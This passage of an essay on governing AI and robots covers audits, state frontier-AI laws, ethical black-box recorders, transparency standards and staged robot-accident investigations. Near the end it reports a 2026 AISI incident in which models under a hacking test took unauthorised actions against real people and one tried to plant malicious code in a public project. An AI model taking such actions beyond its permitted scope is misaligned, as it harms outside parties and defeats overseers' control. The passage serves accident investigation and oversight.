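The comparison explains how an organisation changes better than it explains why it would. A driver whose car keeps breaking down can buy a different make next time, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's screening software is not the software company's customer, so the company loses no sale. In a note to the talk, Winfield wrote that competition had forced manufacturers to improve, but that the biggest AI companies faced no such pressure, which made regulation "both necessary and inevitable".

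In the same talk Winfield said that nobody can inspect ethics into a product. Yet in 2021 he and Jirotka also joined eighteen other authors in proposing inspections by outsiders. The two positions are compatible if auditors examine an organisation's own procedures and records, which is roughly what Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, had in mind. Their audits would apply three principles:

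1. **Assessment.** Before a system goes into use, its developers identify the risks to everyone it might affect and find acceptable ways to reduce them. If the system keeps learning, they also watch for assumptions that have gone out of date.
2. **Audit trail.** The system records what it does, as an ethical black box would, so that investigators can examine failures and decide who is accountable.
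3. **Adherence.** The system follows the rules of each place and industry in which it operates. A robot in assisted living might have to meet a city's privacy rules as well as healthcare regulations.

Auditors would check compliance with yes-or-no rules, drawn by consensus from existing laws, guidelines and good practice. Falco and colleagues modelled this on financial auditing. After the United States introduced common accounting principles in 1973, its securities regulator made listed companies adopt them within 18 months. People now generally trust audited accounts, despite frauds such as the one at Enron.

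Falco and colleagues thought no single body could check every developer, so they looked for several enforcers. Insurers could refuse to cover a fleet of driverless vehicles without an audit. Courts could take audits into account when deciding how much care a company owed the people it injured. Government agencies could fine or close companies that did not comply, although Falco and colleagues preferred incentives such as tax benefits while regulators were still learning about the risks.

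The proposal is easier to enforce than the five pillars partly because it covers less. It deals with the safety of systems that lives or livelihoods depend on, and leaves out social justice and the environment, so it would not cover RoboTed's three environmental hazards. Yes-or-no rules also need an agreed requirement, and "the highest standards of behaviour" can't serve as one.

Auditors may hesitate to fail a developer that pays them. Falco and colleagues noted that auditors of AI systems were not legally liable for misrepresenting a system's safety and risked only their reputations. They suggested licensing auditors, so that a professional or public body could fine or disbar dishonest ones. They acknowledged that their principles still needed testing on working systems.

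### State laws and the White House accord

Leading AI companies adopted some practices like the pillars before any American state required them. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began publishing safety frameworks, which describe how each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI also published its whistleblowing policy in 2024. The companies wrote these documents themselves and could revise them at any time.

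California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this practice compulsory for large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must report incidents within 72 hours and risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which becomes law at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

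In 2018 Winfield thought compulsory transparency reports were unlikely, which proved too pessimistic, at least for the largest companies. The laws overlap with the first and fourth pillars and with the audit proposal, but the overlap is not evidence that legislators had read either paper. The laws also have a narrower purpose. California's frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. A company could comply fully without asking whether a child might believe its chatbot loves her, which is the kind of question a BS 8611 assessment is meant to raise.

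The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

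The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

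Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, because her company sells accredited assessments of AI, but Falco and colleagues had identified the same problem five years earlier. The deadlines are also ordered so that a company could meet them all and still hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

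## Recording what machines do and investigating accidents

An honest company that passes every audit can still build a robot that injures someone, and somebody then has to find out what the robot did and why. Winfield and Jirotka called the ability to do this product transparency, to distinguish it from openness about how an organisation works. They thought it should always be possible to discover why an autonomous system made a decision, especially a harmful one, and explained why machine learning makes this difficult.

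### Systems that learn and machines that reason about ethics

Winfield and Jirotka wrote that existing safety-critical systems contained no AI, because a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests and because a neural network's decisions are opaque, although they also cited several fatal accidents in road trials of driverless cars. They suggested that developers could avoid neural networks, and in support cited a 2017 recommendation by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, that core public agencies stop using "black box" AI.

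Developers have continued to use neural networks, but the problem of verifying them has changed. Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, so testers can examine a fixed version. But testers can't try every possible instruction, and the developer may replace that version within months. Neural networks have become only partly less opaque. Researchers can trace some of the computation inside a network, and a language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not match the process that produced the answer.

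Winfield and Jirotka also looked ahead to machines that reason about ethics. Following the philosopher James Moor, they distinguished implicit ethical agents, which people design to avoid unethical outcomes, from explicit ones, which choose their actions using encoded or learned ethics. They wanted every robot and AI to be at least an implicit ethical agent. A more ambitious design would include an "ethical governor", a process that evaluates the consequences of possible actions and changes the robot's behaviour according to ethical rules. Engineers could either impose the rules as constraints or train the robot on morally difficult situations, but constraints are easier to verify.

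Winfield and Jirotka argued that a care home should supervise a robot more, not less, once it has such a governor, because its designers and users remain responsible for it and a wrong ethical choice could do serious harm. For example, a robot might have to weigh an old man's wish to be left alone against his need for medicine. If it chooses badly, every copy of the robot may make the same mistake, whereas a human carer can be questioned and retrained. In 2018 such machines were still basic research, and Winfield and Jirotka expected them to need radically new regulation.

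### Transparency for different people

People need different explanations of the same robot. An old man who lives with a care robot wants to know why it has just come into his bedroom, an engineer who certifies it needs its specification and test results, and an accident investigator needs a record of the few minutes before the accident. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that therefore defines transparency separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE published the final standard in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, 2022).

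For each group, the draft has a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most that anyone can achieve. Each level describes a property that a system either has or lacks, so an assessor only has to check whether it is present. These are the levels for accident investigators, as the draft's authors summarised them for robots:

| Level | What investigators can use |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the scene around the robot before and during the accident |
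| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing standard and also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

RoboTed, the imaginary teddy bear from Winfield and Winkle's risk assessment, reaches level 2 on this scale if its makers add the data recorder recommended in the assessment. For users it reaches levels 1 and 2, because parents get a manual and an interactive online guide. It doesn't reach level 3 for users, because it can't answer a child who asks "why did you just do that?"

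A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only a suitable user manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues accepted that a claim of compliance alone would mislead people, and wanted makers to report the level for every group. How much transparency is enough depends on the harm a system could do, and they left that decision to an ethical risk assessment. They also acknowledged that some higher levels relied on techniques still being researched, that explanations can make users overconfident, and that a detailed explanation from RoboTed might reveal private information about the child who owns it.

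### The ethical black box

The ethical black box, which Winfield and Jirotka first proposed in 2017, would be the most important source of product transparency for accident investigators. Winfield wanted the law to require one in every robot and in some AI systems, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* The word "ethical" refers to the duty to fit the box, which makes no ethical judgements itself.

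*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a free, open standard for data recorders in social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people. The recorder collects sensor readings, the commands the robot sends to its motors, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

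The draft organises the data into three kinds of record:

- **Meta data.** A single record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives contact details for the person responsible for the robot.
- **Data data.** A single record gives the number of stored entries and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- **Robot data.** Many records describe what the robot sensed and did. When the memory is full, the box overwrites the oldest of them.

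In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors detects an obstacle on its right. The record contains the time, the battery level, the positions of both wheels and all eight sensor readings, followed by a code for the decision to turn left and the reason "obstacle detected". By default, the box might save movements and short-range readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands whenever they arrive.

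Two seconds is a long time in an accident, since a person can fall to the floor in less. The draft also makes nearly all the fields that describe a robot's behaviour optional, including those for its movements and decisions, because robots differ in their equipment. A recorder could therefore apparently conform to the draft while logging little more than the time.

The draft is also weak against tampering. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, which can reveal accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so anyone who altered a record could compute a new code. The draft leaves out the hardware as well. When Winfield announced it in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), he called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he promised further versions.

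Even a complete log might not explain a decision. In the example, the reason is easy to record because the robot follows a simple rule about obstacles. A neural network may have no comparable reason to record, and the draft allows the reason field to be empty. Winfield and Jirotka claimed only that a recorder would make it much easier to discover why a robot acted as it did.

### Three mock accidents

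The recorder is useful only if investigators can work with it. Winfield and Jirotka tested whether they could in RoboTIPS, a publicly funded project that Jirotka led from March 2019 to February 2024. The team expected that investigators would need to combine the recorder's data with witness accounts to explain an accident.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an imaginary case. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators use why-because analysis, linking events as causes and effects and testing each link by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. They find that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to call for help partly because it had lost its connection to the home's wireless hub, and because a cleaner's disinfectant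 had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The robot had detected the lost connection and asked for help aloud, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. One recommendation is that the robot should alert a maintenance engineer instead.

The team staged a version of this accident in Bristol in July 2022, with five volunteers and a Pepper, a commercially available humanoid robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the robot's data. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) had kept the findings of a pilot run that April off his blog so that future volunteers would not learn the answer. However, the 2020 paper had already included a solution to a very similar case.

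The second case, in Oxford in June 2023, concerned psychological harm. A girl had become so attached to her robot dog that it caused her stress, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators used the testimony and the recorder's data to find out why the dog had misbehaved.

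The team's fullest published account is of its third case, staged in Bristol on 21 February 2024. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) used a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things. Its recorder logged 12 values each second. Four were readings from sensors on the wearer's biceps and triceps, and two were control signals for the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

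In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put boxes on high shelves in a warehouse while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul's manager urges him to take a break, but he carries on without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding. The manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

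The volunteers improvised their lines, and only the man playing Paul knew the whole plot. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They interviewed the witnesses before examining the log.

The investigators could not determine what had happened in the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. However, a minor, unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators had low confidence in their conclusion.

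The investigators were highly confident about Paul's accident. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when he fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The team had in fact disconnected it as part of the plot. The log supported Paul's account over his manager's, although the investigators also faulted Paul for working without a supervisor. They recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load if it loses power, and an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working.

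The paper describes the zeros as clear and unambiguous evidence of the power failure, but in the discussion section Winfield, Webb and colleagues add that a broken recorder might also log only zeros. They therefore propose a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, Paul's testimony and the paramedic's difficulty in moving his stiff arm also pointed to the exoskeleton, so the investigators did not have to rely on the zeros alone.

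The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or replay them, which level 5 of the transparency scale would provide. They also wished the team had included an exoskeleton expert. They would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but they warned that a log can mislead because it records only part of what happened.

All three exercises show that investigators can use such a recorder, but not how much difference it makes. No second team investigated the same accidents without the data, so nobody knows whether witness accounts alone would have led to the same conclusions. Two people did in one day what a larger team would normally do over weeks or months, and the volunteers had no job or lawsuit at stake that might have tempted them to lie. The lead investigator in the exoskeleton case, Carl Macrae, is an authority on accident investigation,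 but he had co-written the project's 2020 framework.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could repeat their simulation exactly, but said the same is true of any experiment with real robots and people. That is a fair answer about exact repetition, but it does not explain why they made no comparison, since researchers who study people and robots often compare groups even though no two participants behave alike. The team could have filmed the interviews and shown them to several pairs of investigators, giving the log to only half of the pairs. Because the team knew the true cause of each accident, it could then have counted how many pairs in each half found it.

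### Who should investigate

In April 2018 Winfield and Jack Stilgoe, who had helped to develop the responsible innovation framework, argued in the *Guardian* that self-driving car companies should not be allowed to investigate their own crashes. But investigators need the company's help, because it holds the data and understands the machine. The 2020 framework therefore includes one of the manufacturer's senior engineers in the investigation team, along with a manager from the place where the accident happened. An independent investigator leads the team, which also includes independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them.

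When Winfield, Winkle and colleagues asked whom to call after an accident with a social robot, they found no equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators. They doubted that workplace and social care regulators had the expertise, and thought people would often depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Accident figures were also scarce. The team knew of one case, in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, only because a newspaper had reported it. Five years later, in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, Winfield (2025) wrote that he had successfully lobbied for the conference's call to action to include mandatory incident reporting.

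An incident in July 2026 shows how such questions arise with software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of several companies' models when some of the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and human experts, and found 19 such actions in ten of the runs. It published its first report a week after the discovery. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

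The transcripts served much the same purpose as an ethical black box and had similar limits. AISI could list what the models did, but in August it could not tell when they had understood that their actions were real. In October AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why one of the models had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. With software, unlike with a crashed car, investigators can run the same situation again with one detail changed.

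AISI had no product to defend, but it had designed the test, so it was partly investigating itself. It openly acknowledged its mistakes, including faulty instructions to the models and a lack of live monitoring. Anthropic, which had made the model behind 17 of the 19 actions, told Axios that it was conducting its own inquiry (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), and it published an assessment in October. By Stilgoe and Winfield's standard, neither AISI nor Anthropic was independent enough to settle the matter.

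AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. The two were still discussing its scope. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR over some separate incidents in its own testing. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. These reviews are closer to what Stilgoe and Winfield wanted, but they depend on the consent of the organisation under review, whereas an air accident investigator has the legal power to demand evidence.

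Some laws now go further. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, to reduce future risk without assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. The act applies only to vehicles, so its inspectors could not investigate Rose's care robot. The EU AI Act covers more kinds of system and requires automatic logging for high-risk AI. But after a serious incident, it requires the system's provider to investigate and cooperate with the authorities, so the company keeps much of the task that Stilgoe and Winfield wanted to take away from it.
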